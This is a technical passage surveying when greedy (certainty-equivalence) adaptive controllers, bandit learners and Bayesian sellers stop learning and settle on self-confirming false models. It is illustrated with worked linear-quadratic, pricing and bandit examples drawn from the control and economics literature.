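The system starts in state 1 with u = 1, and it moves with probability 0.51, 0.52 or 0.53, depending on α. If it moves, the estimate becomes 0.03, the candidate that makes moving most probable. If it stays, the estimate becomes 0.01. The true value, 0.02, lies between the other two candidates, so neither outcome can make it the estimate. In both cases the next control is u = 2, which multiplies α by zero, so the system leaves state 1 with probability 0.5 whatever α is. All later observations are equally probable under all three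 candidates, so the estimate stays wrong forever. Clifton simulated the example and got both predicted outcomes, with the estimate staying at 0.01 in one run and at 0.03 in another.

This example is contrived because Borkar and Varaiya assigned the control laws rather than deriving them from a cost. But the same mechanism occurs in linear-quadratic control when each law is optimal for its model. Campi and Kumar cite a proof that with a finite list of candidate pairs (A, B), the least-squares estimate can converge to a false pair with positive probability, and that the controller's average cost is then above the optimum.

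In the scalar system, suppose the list consists of the true model (1, 1) and the false model (0.8, 0.6), σ = 1, and the controller starts at x = 1 with the correct gain. The true model predicts a next state of 0.382, and the false one predicts 0.429. There is a 49 per cent chance that the noise carries the state above the midpoint between them. If it does, the false model fits better and the controller switches to that model's gain, 0.5. From then on the two models make the same predictions and the same errors, so the false model keeps its lead, however small.

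With a continuum of candidate models, the leading model's advantage doesn't become fixed as neatly, because there are always neighbouring models that fit slightly better or worse. Whether the estimates converge to the curve at all is a separate question.

### Why the right gain requires the right model

The controller needs only the optimal gain, not the values of a and b, and many models have the same optimal gain as the true system. In the scalar system, for example, the model (0.915, 0.671) also has an optimal gain of 0.618. Polderman calls the set of such models H. Its dimension is n², the number of entries in A, so finding some member of H looks easier than finding the true system.

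He proved that, for a greedy controller, learning the optimal gain is no easier than learning the true model. Suppose the estimate is (0.915, 0.671). The controller then applies the optimal gain, but its model predicts that half of each deviation will remain, while the true share is 0.382. Because the data contradict this prediction, later fits change the estimate, and the controller can lose the optimal gain as a result. The estimate therefore cannot settle on a model that gives the right gain but the wrong closed loop.

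An estimate that stays unchanged and also gives the right gain must be in both G and H. In the scalar system, only the true model is in both. Any model in both sets has the true optimal gain k and the true closed loop f, and therefore the true p, since p depends only on k and f. The condition k = b'pf then determines b', and a' = f + b'k determines a'.

Polderman's theorem extends this to matrices. He assumes that the controller observes the state, that the numbers of states and inputs are known, and that the input penalty is positive definite. Every model in the class must have a B with independent columns, inputs that can drive the system to any state, and a cost that every state affects. If the true A has an inverse, the true model is the only one in both G and H. In continuous time, A need not have an inverse. In discrete time, if A has no inverse, other models can also belong to both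 sets. For example, if a = 0 in the scalar system, deviations vanish by themselves and the best input is zero, whatever the value of b.

Polderman works with a deterministic system, but the algebra still holds with noise, because noise enters the true and the false model in the same way. The proof does not depend on the estimation method, so it applies to every greedy controller that learns from its own closed-loop data. It shows only where a successful learner must end up and gives no probability of success or failure. Polderman explicitly does not claim convergence to G in general, although he notes that it occurs for one-dimensional states.

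He credits the one-dimensional version of his theorem to the 1985 paper *Will the self-tuning approach work for general cost criteria?* by Lin, Kumar and Seidman. They studied a scalar state with a quadratic cost and one particular estimation algorithm. To find the algorithm's possible limits, they used a method of Lennart Ljung's that replaces the noisy sequence of estimates with a differential equation for their average drift. According to Vignola and colleagues, Lin, Kumar and Seidman concluded that certainty equivalence can fail to reach the optimal controller for costs other than the variance of the output.

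### Minimum variance control and the self-tuning regulator

Lin, Kumar and Seidman asked about *general* cost criteria because greedy control had a good record with one special criterion, minimum variance. Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark introduced a greedy controller, the self-tuning regulator, in 1973. *Self tuning regulators* (1975) classes such regulators as "nondual", in Feldbaum's sense that they make no deliberate trials. In its best-known form, the regulator uses the minimum-variance criterion, which means it tries to keep the output as close to its target as possible and puts no penalty on the input.

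In the scalar system this means setting r = 0. The best input is then u = -(a/b)x, which makes the closed-loop coefficient zero and leaves only noise in the next state. This input depends on a and b only through their ratio.

The optimality condition for a false model is rk = b'pf. When r = 0, the left side is zero, so f must be zero. For a = b = 1 that means k = 1, the gain that had no false model when r was positive. It now has infinitely many, since every model (c, c) with c not zero predicts a closed loop of zero under this gain. But k = 1 is optimal for all of them and for the true system. Vignola and colleagues describe this in terms of directions, noting that under optimal feedback the invisible changes multiply a and b by the same factor, which preserves their ratio. A controller that settles on (2, 2) overestimates both coefficients by a factor of two but still controls the system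 optimally.

A wrong ratio, by contrast, shows up in the observations. The model (1, 2) leads to a gain of 0.5 and predicts that this gain will remove a deviation completely. Half of the deviation actually remains, so the estimate has to change.

Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985), in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, proved that the regulator can settle on wrong parameter estimates that still give the right control law. Stochastic approximation needs less computation than least squares. It shifts the estimate a little after each observation, in proportion to the latest prediction error. Under minimum variance control, if the system has no "reduced-order" minimum variance controller, meaning one with fewer terms than the general form, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. This multiple differs from 1 with positive probability, and in some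 cases with certainty. If a reduced-order controller does exist, the control still converges to a minimum variance law, but only when averaged over time.

In the scalar case, the algorithm moves the estimate (a', b') along the data vector (x, u). The controller chooses u so that a'x + b'u = 0, which makes the data vector perpendicular to the estimate. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step makes the estimate longer. Suppose the truth is (1, 1), with length 1.41, and the first estimate is (1, 2), with length 2.24. The estimate can turn until it points in the true direction, which is all that the control requires, but it can't shrink to the true length. It ends at some (c, c) with c at least 1.58 in absolute value.

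Kumar and Praly (1986) distinguish self-optimality, where the average cost reaches its minimum, from self-tuning, where the control law converges to the optimal one. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines had proved self-optimality for some minimum variance algorithms, and Becker and colleagues then proved self-tuning for a fixed target. Neither property requires the parameter estimates to converge to the true values.

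Pole assignment shares this property with minimum variance control. The designer prescribes the closed loop, say f = 0.3, instead of minimising a cost function, and the controller chooses the gain that would achieve it under the estimated model. A self-confirming model predicts its closed loop correctly, so the true closed loop is also 0.3 and the gain must be right. The chapter headings of a monograph by Polderman describe a "conflux" of identification and control for pole assignment and a "conflict" between them for linear-quadratic control. When the goal fixes the closed loop in advance, the data that the controller inevitably collects are enough to find the right gain. When control effort is penalised, the best closed loop depends on a and b, so a controller using a false model can aim for the wrong closed loop and still achieve it.

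Ziemann and Sandberg draw a similar contrast from experiment design. They cite a 1986 result by Michel Gevers and Ljung that the most useful experiment for designing a minimum variance controller is to run that controller. But in linear-quadratic control with an input penalty, running the optimal feedback is typically a singular experiment, meaning that it gives no information in some directions.

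The exception does not cover small penalties. With r = 0.01 in place of 1, the best gain in the scalar system is 0.99 and the minimum average cost is about 1.01σ². Yet the gain 0.5 still has a self-confirming model, roughly (0.504, 0.0075), and a controller that settles there has an average cost of 1.34σ², about a third above the minimum. This model is much further from the truth than (0.8, 0.6) was, so a controller with a sensible initial estimate may be unlikely to reach it, but such a model exists for every positive penalty, however small. Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, had argued that greedy control of input-output models with correlated noise will not generally tune itself once the cost includes the variance of the input. He expected an exception where the delay between input and output is long enough.

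Faradonbeh and colleagues point out that much of the classical theory concerns tracking a reference with no input penalty, and that its results do not apply when there is one. Dropping the penalty in order to use those results is not obviously wise. In the system with r = 1, a minimum variance regulator would reliably reach a gain of 1, but its cost would be 2σ² per step, which is 24 per cent above the optimum. The controller stuck on the false model (0.8, 0.6) has a cost 3 per cent above the optimum.

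## How likely is a greedy learner to get stuck?

A self-confirming model does harm only if the controller's estimates settle on it. How often this happens depends on the noise, the first few observations and the way the greedy rule turns estimates into inputs. Economists and statisticians first studied this question in static problems, where the response depends only on the current input.

### Aiming at a target

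In the simplest static problem, the response is y = βu + w, with β unknown, and the aim is to keep y close to a non-zero target y*. The greedy input is y*/b, where b is the current estimate of β. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, builds on his 1974 proof that this controller always learns β. The estimate b converges to a finite number, so y*/b can't shrink to zero. The sum of squared inputs therefore grows without limit, and the estimation error goes to zero.

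With two inputs, the controller can hit the target without learning their separate effects. Taylor simulated y = β1u1 + β2u2 + w with true effects of 1 and 2, a target of 1 and unit noise, in 100 runs of 3,000 periods. Many pairs of inputs reach the target if the estimates are right, and one of his rules picks the pair whose outcome can be predicted most precisely from past data. Between period 10 and period 3,000, the mean squared control error fell from 0.0127 to 0.0004, but the variance of the estimate of β1 fell only from 3.97 to 3.76, and that of β2 from 7.97 to 7.42. The rule picks combinations of inputs whose joint effect is already well estimated, so its choices lie almost at right angles to the most informative direction. Not knowing the separate effects does no harm while the target stays the same, but Taylor notes that a policy maker whose goals change would need them.

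Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a linear model with two unknown parameters. In the version that later work took up, y = α + βu + w, and the best input is (y* - α)/β. Taylor and Anderson found that the greedy input converges to this value with probability one, and with a variance as small as any consistent rule can achieve. The simulations did not confirm that the separate estimates of α and β converge. If they do, they converge slowly, at a rate of about 1/log t.

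The logarithm comes from summing the squared errors in the greedy input. When α is unknown, the information about the slope β is the sum of (u - ū)², where ū is the average input, because the slope and the level cannot be separated if the input is constant. After t periods the greedy input is off by about σ/(β√t). The squares of these errors add up to about (σ²/β²) log t, so the slope estimate has a variance of about β²/log t. After a million periods its standard error would still be 27 per cent of the slope.

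### Stuck at the edge of the allowed range

According to Keskin and Zeevi, these simulations led to a conjecture that repeated least squares is consistent. Lai and Robbins (1982) disproved it in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* with a counterexample in which the inputs must stay within a bounded range. With positive probability, the greedy input reaches one end of the range after finitely many periods and stays there.

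For example, let α = 0, β = 1 and σ = 1, with a target of zero and inputs between -1 and 1, so that the best input is zero. The controller starts with u = 0 and then tries u = 1. Suppose the first response is 2 instead of something near 0, while the responses at u = 1 average about 1, their true mean. The fitted line then slopes the wrong way, from 2 at u = 0 to about 1 at u = 1. It doesn't reach zero until about u = 2, so the controller applies the largest input allowed, which is 1 again.

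While the controller stays at u = 1, new observations make the right end of the line more accurate but leave the left end at 2. It stays there as long as the running average of the responses at u = 1 remains between 0 and 2. The true mean is 1, so the average has at least a 60 per cent chance of remaining in that range forever. The first response is 2 or more with probability 2.3 per cent, so the overall chance of getting stuck in this way is above 1 per cent. A stuck controller misses the target by 1 on average in every period, even though the first input it tried was the right one.

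Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that a greedy seller can fail in a similar way and never find the optimal price. The seller chooses a price p between a lower and an upper limit, and expected demand is an increasing function of a0 + a1p, with a0 positive, a1 negative and both unknown. The greedy price maximises revenue under the current estimates. The controller in the earlier problem knew which response it wanted, but the seller also has to learn which level of demand is best. Den Boer and Zwart propose a rule that keeps each new price away from the average of past prices. Keskin and Zeevi class their proof that greedy pricing can fail as a variant of Lai and Robbins's boundary result.

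For example, suppose expected demand is 10 - p at price p, and prices can range from 1 to 8. The best price is 5, which earns an average of 25 a week. The seller first charges 4, where expected demand is 6, but has a bad week and sells only 2 units. He then charges 8 and again sells about 2 units, which is the expected demand at that price. His fitted line is now roughly flat, so he concludes that price has no effect on demand and keeps charging 8, earning an average of 16 a week. He would lower the price only if average sales at 8 fell below 1.33 units, two thirds of the first week's sales. His model is self-confirming because it predicts demand correctly at the only price he charges.

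In both examples, one unlucky observation is followed by ordinary data. The limit on the range also matters. Without it, the greedy input would change slightly with every new estimate and keep providing information about the slope. It may seem that the problem would go away without such limits.

### When the information runs out

Keskin and Zeevi prove that a greedy controller does not always learn the true parameter. In their basic model, the response is y = θu + w, where θ is the unknown parameter, u is the input (x in their notation), and w is Gaussian noise. Both θ and u can take any real value. The controller estimates θ by least squares and applies u = ψ(estimate), where ψ is a known function that always rises or always falls, with a slope bounded away from zero and infinity. Such a function equals zero at exactly one estimate, ζ. If the estimate is ζ, the input is zero, so the response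 is pure noise and the estimate stays at ζ.

One example is a physician who knows how patients respond on average to the standard dose, but not how strongly they respond to changes in it. Here u is the difference between the dose given and the standard dose. If the physician's estimate of θ leads them to choose exactly the standard dose, treating more patients with it reveals nothing about any other dose.

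Let J be the sum of all squared inputs so far and M the sum of all products uw. The least-squares estimate equals θ + M/J. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that, when θ differs from ζ, the estimate converges to θ if J grows without limit and to ζ if J stays finite. The first case holds because the variance of M grows only in proportion to J, so M/J goes to zero by a law of large numbers. The second holds because J can stay finite only if the inputs go to zero, and ψ goes to zero only at ζ.

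Theorem 1 states that J stays finite with positive probability. The proof is by contradiction. If J grew without limit with probability one, the estimates would converge to θ and so eventually stay away from ζ. But Keskin and Zeevi construct an event of positive probability in which every estimate from the second period on lies in a narrow interval next to ζ, on the far side from θ. The first noise term moves the estimate into the interval. The estimate then remains there if the running average of the noise stays within certain limits forever, which happens with positive probability. The estimate would have to pass ζ, where the inputs are weakest, to reach θ.

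The update formula shows why ζ attracts the estimates. If ψ(estimate) = estimate - 1, then ζ = 1 and the input equals the gap between the estimate and 1. Each new observation multiplies this gap by 1 + e/J, where e is the prediction error. Close to ζ, e is almost pure noise, so the gap is equally likely to rise or fall. But a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves only 99 per cent of the original gap, so over many periods the gap tends towards zero. With J = 10 and σ = 3, it typically shrinks by about 5 per cent per period. As the gap shrinks, so do the inputs, which means J stops growing and the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate. If θ is above 1, it raises the estimate on average, but by an amount proportional to the square of the gap, which shrinks faster than the gap itself.

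This calculation works only if J is fairly large compared with the noise. In the example, if J is below about 2, single observations move the estimate so much that the gap tends to grow.

### One run in five

Keskin and Zeevi simulated this case with θ = 2.5, σ = 3 and a first input of 1. About 20 per cent of the 2,000 runs had settled at 1 after 10,000 periods and were still there after 30,000. The others approached 2.5.

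The risk of getting stuck depends heavily on the first observation. The first estimate is 2.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, so it falls below 1 with probability 31 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the runs end at 1, so at least about a third of the runs that start below 1 must recover. With a noise standard deviation of 1, or a first input of 3, only 7 per cent of first estimates would be below 1. The 20 per cent figure therefore applies to a noisy system with a small first input, and is little guide to the risk in other cases. A nonlinear example in the same paper, with twice the noise, gives 30 per cent.

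The estimates also converge faster to the wrong value than to the right one. In the successful runs, the mean squared error falls like 1/t. In the runs that get stuck, the mean squared distance to the wrong value, 1, falls roughly like exp(-0.01t), halving about every 70 periods. So an estimate that has stopped moving is no evidence that the controller has learned the true value.

Proposition 2 shows that the controller avoids getting stuck if θ is known in advance to lie in a range that excludes ζ and the controller keeps its estimates within that range. The estimates then converge to θ with probability one. In the example, if θ is known to be at least 1.5, the input is never below 0.5, so J grows by at least 0.25 per period. The restriction works because no admissible estimate makes the input zero. Taylor's one-input controller is safe for the same reason, since no finite estimate makes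 y*/b zero.

### If the true parameter changes

A changing θ does not always dislodge the estimate. Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back repeatedly, and 20 per cent of the runs still ended at 1. Their Theorem 2 covers all changes that stay within fixed bounds and eventually keep θ on one side of ζ, at some distance from it. When the input is zero, the response is y = w whatever θ is, so the controller cannot detect that θ has changed. Steadily varying the input is enough to rule out incomplete learning.

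Larger changes in θ can make the learner more likely to get stuck. When θ followed a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, about 45 per cent of the runs got stuck. A random walk keeps returning to values near ζ, where the best input is close to zero.

Steady movement away from ζ does help. With θ = 1 + √(8 log(t + 1)), which reaches only 9.6 after 10,000 periods, more than 96 per cent of the runs followed the true value. As θ grows, the same input produces a larger response while the noise stays the same, so strong evidence soon accumulates against an estimate near ζ. Theorem 3 guarantees any desired accuracy, with probability as close to one as desired, if θ drifts away from ζ at least as fast as √(κ log(t + 1)) for a large enough κ and stays within a fairly narrow band. At this noise level the theorem requires κ above 280, though 8 was enough in the simulation. The critical rate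 is therefore a sufficient condition, and Keskin and Zeevi say that its logarithmic form comes from their method of proof.

### What carries over to linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, noise moves the state at every step and the controller responds, so the inputs die out only if the gain does. In the scalar system where a is known and stable and b is unknown, the information about b is the sum of K²x². Because x keeps moving, this sum can stay finite only if the gain K goes to zero, which happens if the estimate of b goes to zero.

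Near zero, the gain is about c times the estimate, where c = aQ/((1 - a²)R), or about 4.7 for a = 0.9 and Q = R = 1. Substituting this gain into the least-squares update shows that each step multiplies a small estimate by about 1 - cxw/J, where J now includes the weight of the prior. The noise w is independent of the current state x, so the average factor is again about 1 and the estimate again tends to shrink. A small initial estimate can therefore delay learning and, in an unlucky run, shrink further before the evidence arrives.

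This is an inference from the static case, not a theorem. Keskin and Zeevi assume that the input moves in one direction as the estimate rises, but the optimal gain first rises with b and then falls, because a small gain is enough when b is large. The safe case seems to carry over too. If |a| is 1 or more, no finite estimate of b leads to a gain of zero, and the reasoning of Proposition 2 suggests that the controller learns b.

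The problem is harder when both a and b are unknown, and there is then a curve of self-confirming models. In the similar static model y = α + βu + w, an input equal to the average of all past inputs leaves the estimated slope unchanged. Similarly, in the dynamic problem, a gain equal to the average of all past gains, weighted by x², leaves the estimate of b unchanged. The information about b is the weighted sum of the gains' squared deviations from that average, so it depends on how much the gain keeps changing.

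If the noise is Gaussian and the controller uses regularised least squares, its estimates are the posterior means under a Gaussian prior. For almost all true values of a and b, these converge with probability one, whatever rule chooses the inputs. The state keeps moving, so if the gain also converges, the controller learns its closed loop correctly. The limit of the estimates must therefore lie on the curve of self-confirming models. It is the true model if the information about b grows without bound, and almost certainly a false one if that information stays finite.

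A rough calculation narrowly favors learning over getting stuck. After t steps, estimation error still shifts the gain by roughly 1/√t, as it shifts the inputs in Taylor and Anderson's problem, and the squares of these shifts add up to roughly log t. This suggests that a greedy controller that keeps using its input approaches the true model, but far too slowly to be useful. Its squared error, and therefore its excess cost per step, would fall like 1/log t. Regret would then grow like T/log T, which is about 72,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for square-root regret.

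Such slow learning is hard to distinguish from no learning in a simulation. Keskin and Zeevi also simulated greedy pricing with unknown α and β, whose true values were 1.1 and -0.5, giving a best price of 1.1. After 10,000 periods, different runs seemed to have settled at different prices. They interpret this as incomplete learning but leave the proof to future work because the uninformative price is not fixed in advance. But log t is only 9.2 after 10,000 periods, so the prices might still be moving toward the best price.

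In all the clear cases of lock-in, something stops these small movements. In Lai and Robbins's problem, the limit on the inputs stops them, and in Keskin and Zeevi's, they shrink along with the input. With a finite list of candidate models, as in Borkar and Varaiya's example, the estimate has no neighbouring values to move to.

Papers on linear-quadratic control often treat the inconsistency of certainty equivalence as settled. Wang and Janson (2021), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, write that the unmodified method is "known to be inconsistent" and cite two works, one by Becker, Kumar and Wei and one by Lai and Robbins. Neither work gives the probability that a greedy controller with an input penalty ends up with the wrong gain. Becker, Kumar and Wei study minimum variance control, where wrong parameters can be harmless, and Lai and Robbins study a static response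 without a state. Faradonbeh and colleagues also call certainty equivalence inconsistent in general, and they describe the existing results on parameter estimation as scarce and incomplete.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the gains must converge to the optimal gain, and any model the data cannot rule out must share both this gain and the true closed loop. If A is invertible, Polderman's theorem then implies that a greedy controller's estimates can settle only on the true model. For such systems, the probability of linear regret is therefore at least the probability that the estimates settle on a false model.

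Wang and Janson study a controller that adds fading random noise to the greedy input, and they prove that its estimates converge. Even this controller learns most slowly in the invisible directions, where the errors in A and B nearly cancel in the closed loop. With the noise schedule that gives the best growth rate of regret, the error in the closed loop falls like t^(-1/2), but the error in B falls only like t^(-1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. After a million steps, t^(-1/2) is 0.001 and t^(-1/4) is about 0.03.

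### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) determines exactly when greedy learning can fail in bandit problems with finitely many models. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown mean. The greedy algorithm estimates the mean rewards by least squares and chooses the arm with the highest estimate.

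A greedy algorithm can get stuck on the worse of two unrelated arms. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The algorithm tries each arm once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The better arm's average is then zero and the worse arm's will always be positive, so the algorithm never returns to the better arm.

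Often, however, the learner knows how the arms are related. If it knows that the two mean rewards add up to 1, it can conclude that an arm with a mean of 0.4 is the worse one, and greedy learning succeeds. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if, for every suboptimal arm, knowing the arm's true mean is enough to conclude that it is suboptimal. A problem without this property has a decoy, a false model that correctly predicts the mean reward of its best arm, even though that arm is actually suboptimal.

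They prove that greedy learning has sublinear regret for any starting data if and only if there is no decoy. Without a decoy, regret grows at most logarithmically, and the problem is so easy that any algorithm succeeds if it avoids arms it has confidently identified as suboptimal. With a decoy and one starting sample per arm, the greedy algorithm has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret is linear.

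The proof of failure relies on two independent events. The starting samples of all other arms must fall close to the values the decoy predicts, and the running average of the decoy's arm must then stay close to its true mean. The same combination of a bad start and ordinary data traps the seller at a price of 8.

The theorem's lower bound on the probability of failure is of little practical use. It has the form exp(-O(n/Γ²)), where n is the number of arms and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the decoy's mean for an arm and any other model's mean for the same arm. With two arms, Γ = 0.1 and a constant of one, the bound is exp(-200). Slivkins and colleagues concede that the probability may be very small. The theorem shows where failure is possible, but the failure probabilities of 15 and 20 per cent in the examples have to come from direct calculation or simulation.

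Decoys are common even when all rewards depend on a few shared parameters. Suppose each arm is a pair of signs, (±1, ±1), whose mean reward is its dot product with an unknown vector. If the true vector is (0.75, 0.25), the best arm is (1, 1), with a mean of 1. The vector (0.25, -0.25) is a decoy. It predicts that (1, -1) is the best arm, with a mean of 0.5, and that arm's true mean is also 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5. The errors in the two coefficients cancel for this arm, much as the errors in a and b cancel under a self-confirming model. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems of this kind have decoys, after the parameters are rounded to a grid.

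They extend the result to learners that observe more than the reward, such as the whole course of an episode. The greedy learner picks the model that makes the data most probable, as Borkar and Varaiya's controller did. A decoy is then a model that gives the correct distribution of everything the learner observes while following the model's optimal policy, even though that policy is suboptimal for the true system. Decoys are therefore the self-confirming models whose policies are suboptimal, which excludes harmless cases such as the model (2, 2) in minimum variance control.

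Despite this match, the theorem does not cover the linear-quadratic problem. It assumes finitely many models and policies, independent rounds, and a bound on the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the same observation. Gaussian noise violates that bound. A separate theorem allows infinitely many models but only finitely many arms, and it requires a decoy that stays in the model class when all its rewards change slightly. On the scalar curve, each model has a different optimal gain, so treating gains as arms would require infinitely many arms.

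In the extension to contextual bandits, the learner sees varying circumstances before each choice. If rewards are linear and each arm's circumstances vary enough, independently of those of the other arms, no decoys exist, because the rewards under any fixed policy determine all the parameters. The linear-quadratic controller lacks this independent variation even when there is noise in the state, because the feedback determines u from x.

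## Can it be rational to stop learning?

A greedy controller ignores what it could learn from an action. In the 1970s, economists began to ask whether a decision maker who weighs the value of information and plans ahead without error is sure to learn the truth. They found that he may still stop learning before he finds it, and that stopping can be the best policy given what he knows.

### A shop with two prices

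Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know demand and can choose only from a short list of prices. Each price is like an arm of a bandit problem, because the seller finds out what it earns only by charging it. The seller is Bayesian, so he assigns probabilities to the possible states of demand and updates them after each customer's decision. He maximises expected discounted revenue over an endless future, with revenue from each customer counting δ < 1 times as much as revenue from the one before. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, even the optimal policy for this problem has a positive probability of never identifying the best price.

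A small example in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) works well as a pricing problem. At a price of 2, every customer buys whether demand is weak or strong, so the seller earns 2 per customer and learns nothing about demand. At a price of 3, a customer buys with probability 1/2 if demand is weak and 5/6 if it is strong, so the seller earns an average of 1.5 or 2.5 per customer. Once he charges 2, his beliefs stop changing, so he goes on charging 2 forever.

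Let q be the probability the seller gives to weak demand. A seller who cares only about the next customer tries the higher price if q is below 1/2. A patient seller also tries it at higher values of q, up to a limit. To find an upper bound for that limit, suppose that a single customer at price 3 would reveal the state of demand with certainty. Trying that price would cost q - 0.5 in expected revenue now. With probability 1 - q it would reveal strong demand, and the seller would gain 0.5 on every later customer, worth 0.5δ/(1 - δ) today. The trial pays only if q is below 1/(2 - δ), or 0.91 for δ = 0.9. A real customer reveals much less, so the true limit is lower.

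Suppose that demand is strong, δ is 0.9 and the seller starts with q = 1/2. A refusal is three times as likely under weak demand as under strong demand, so each one triples the odds on weak demand. Three refusals in a row bring the odds to 27 to 1 and q to 0.96, by which point he has certainly switched to the lower price. He then earns 2 from each customer instead of 2.5 for as long as he trades, although he has made no error in his calculations. The chance of three refusals at the start is 1 in 216, and other unlucky sequences can lead to the same result.

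### Two demand lines that cross

McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found that a seller can stop learning even when he can choose from a continuous range of prices. One might expect such a seller always to experiment a little, because he can change his price by a penny and avoid the fixed cost of trying another price from a short list.

For example, suppose expected weekly demand at price p is either 10 - p or 14 - 2p. The best price is 5 in the first case, with expected revenue of 25 a week, and 3.50 in the second, with expected revenue of 24.50. At a price of 4, expected sales are 6 in both cases.

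A seller who thinks the two lines equally likely expects demand of 12 - 1.5p. His expected revenue is p(12 - 1.5p), which is highest at a price of 4. At that price he sells 6 units a week on average whichever line is correct, so if the noise in sales is also the same under both lines, nothing he observes can favour either one. His belief stays at 1/2, his price stays at 4, and he earns an average of 24 a week when he could have earned 25 or 24.50, depending on which line is correct.

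Unlike the seller who got stuck at a price of 8 after fitting a flat demand line by least squares, this seller has no false beliefs. He knows that one of the two lines is correct and that he cannot tell which, but an impatient seller has no reason to pay to find out.

Few sellers would start with a belief of exactly 1/2, but *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) showed that beliefs can converge to such a point. The seller in the paper serves one customer at a time, sees only whether the customer buys, and charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. This policy is myopic but differs slightly from certainty equivalence, because it averages over the seller's whole belief instead of using a single estimate.

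Harrison and colleagues proved that with two linear demand curves, the seller's belief can never jump over the point at which the myopic price is uninformative. In the example of the crossing lines, suppose ten customers come each week, and each buys with probability (10 - p)/10 or (14 - 2p)/10, depending on which line is true. A seller who gives the line 10 - p a probability of 0.40 charges 3.875. A purchase lowers that probability to 0.395 and a refusal raises it to 0.408. As the probability approaches 1/2, the price approaches 4, where the lines cross, so each customer reveals less and the belief moves in smaller steps.

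A seller who starts on the wrong side of that point therefore never learns which line is correct. Suppose he initially gives the line 10 - p a probability of 0.3. If that line is correct, his belief would have to pass 1/2 to reach the truth, which is impossible, so it converges to 1/2 with certainty. If 14 - 2p is correct, his belief converges either to 0, the truth, or to 1/2. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals his present one, so the two limits must average 0.3 when weighted by their probabilities. By his own reckoning, he therefore has a 60 per cent chance of getting stuck at 1/2. The case where 10 - p is correct accounts for 0.3 of this 0.6, so the other 0.3 must come from the case where 14 - 2p is correct. Since that case has a probability of 0.7, he gets stuck in it with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

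The simulations by Harrison and colleagues used a similar pair of demand lines, 1.4 - 0.9p and 0.8 - 0.3p. After 500 customers, the myopic seller had lost about 27 customers' worth of ideal revenue, and the loss was still growing in proportion to the number of customers. With a pair of S-shaped demand curves, the loss levelled off at about 4 customers' worth. Expected revenue has two peaks in this case, and the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as one peak overtakes the other. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies between these two prices, so the seller never charges it. He learns the true demand curve quickly, but only because the curves happen to have this shape.

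### Where beliefs can come to rest

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a decision maker who discounts the future and can give up reward now to gain information. They proved that under general conditions the decision maker's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth.

Convergence follows from the same fact that gave the 43 per cent. If the seller expected his probability for one of the models to be higher tomorrow, he should already have raised it today. His probability therefore has no predictable drift. In other words, it is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. This holds under any policy. It also holds in the true environment if the seller gave the true model a positive probability at the start.

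Battigalli and Lanzani give the full argument for finitely many models and actions. At a resting point, the decision maker's beliefs have stopped changing, so the action he keeps taking must be uninformative. All the models he still considers possible therefore predict the same results for that action. The true model is among them, so the predictions are correct.

The action must also have the highest immediate expected reward, however patient the decision maker is. If another action had a higher one, he could switch to it forever, ignore everything it taught him, and still do better than with his present action, which teaches him nothing. His present action would then not be optimal.

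A far-sighted decision maker can therefore stop learning only at beliefs where a myopic one could also stop. In the crossing example, these beliefs are certainty and 1/2. A far-sighted decision maker may also keep learning at a belief where a myopic one would stop. Each belief at which learning can stop is a Bayesian analogue of the self-confirming model.

The problem and the discount factor determine whether an optimal policy can lead to one of the incomplete resting points. Easley and Kiefer found cases in which complete learning is optimal and constructed a class of examples in which incomplete learning is optimal.

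### An unknown line

Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) came closest to the linear-quadratic control problem. They studied optimal control of a linear process with unknown coefficients, again with discounting, and proved that both beliefs and actions converge, without assuming a particular family of prior distributions. In the simplest case the outcome is y = α + βu + w, with α and β unknown. For this case, Wieland explains in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* that the decision maker learns both coefficients if the inputs never settle, but if they settle on a value, he learns the average outcome at that input and possibly nothing else.

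Unlike the heated room, this problem has no state that noise keeps changing, so the input changes only when beliefs do, and learning stops more easily.

One of Wieland's examples shows how a cautious decision maker can get stuck. The target for y is zero and the loss is y². He estimates α at 4 and β at 0, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is -1. The variance of the average outcome, α + βu, is then 1 - 2u + u² = (u - 1)². He therefore knows that an input of 1 gives an average outcome of exactly 4, but not whether raising the input would raise or lower the outcome. His expected loss, leaving out the noise, is 16 + (u - 1)². This is lowest at u = 1, the only input from which he learns nothing new. If he is myopic, he will choose that input in every period and miss the target by an average of 4, even though some other input would bring the average outcome to zero unless β is exactly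 zero.

A greedy controller with the same estimates would treat the slope as known to be zero, so it would rate all inputs equally. Wieland's myopic decision maker accounts for his uncertainty, but only as a risk to the next outcome, not as something he could reduce.

Wieland computed the optimal policy numerically. For this belief and a discount factor of 0.75, the best input is 2.545. This input raises the expected loss in the current period from 16 to 18.4 but provides information about the slope.

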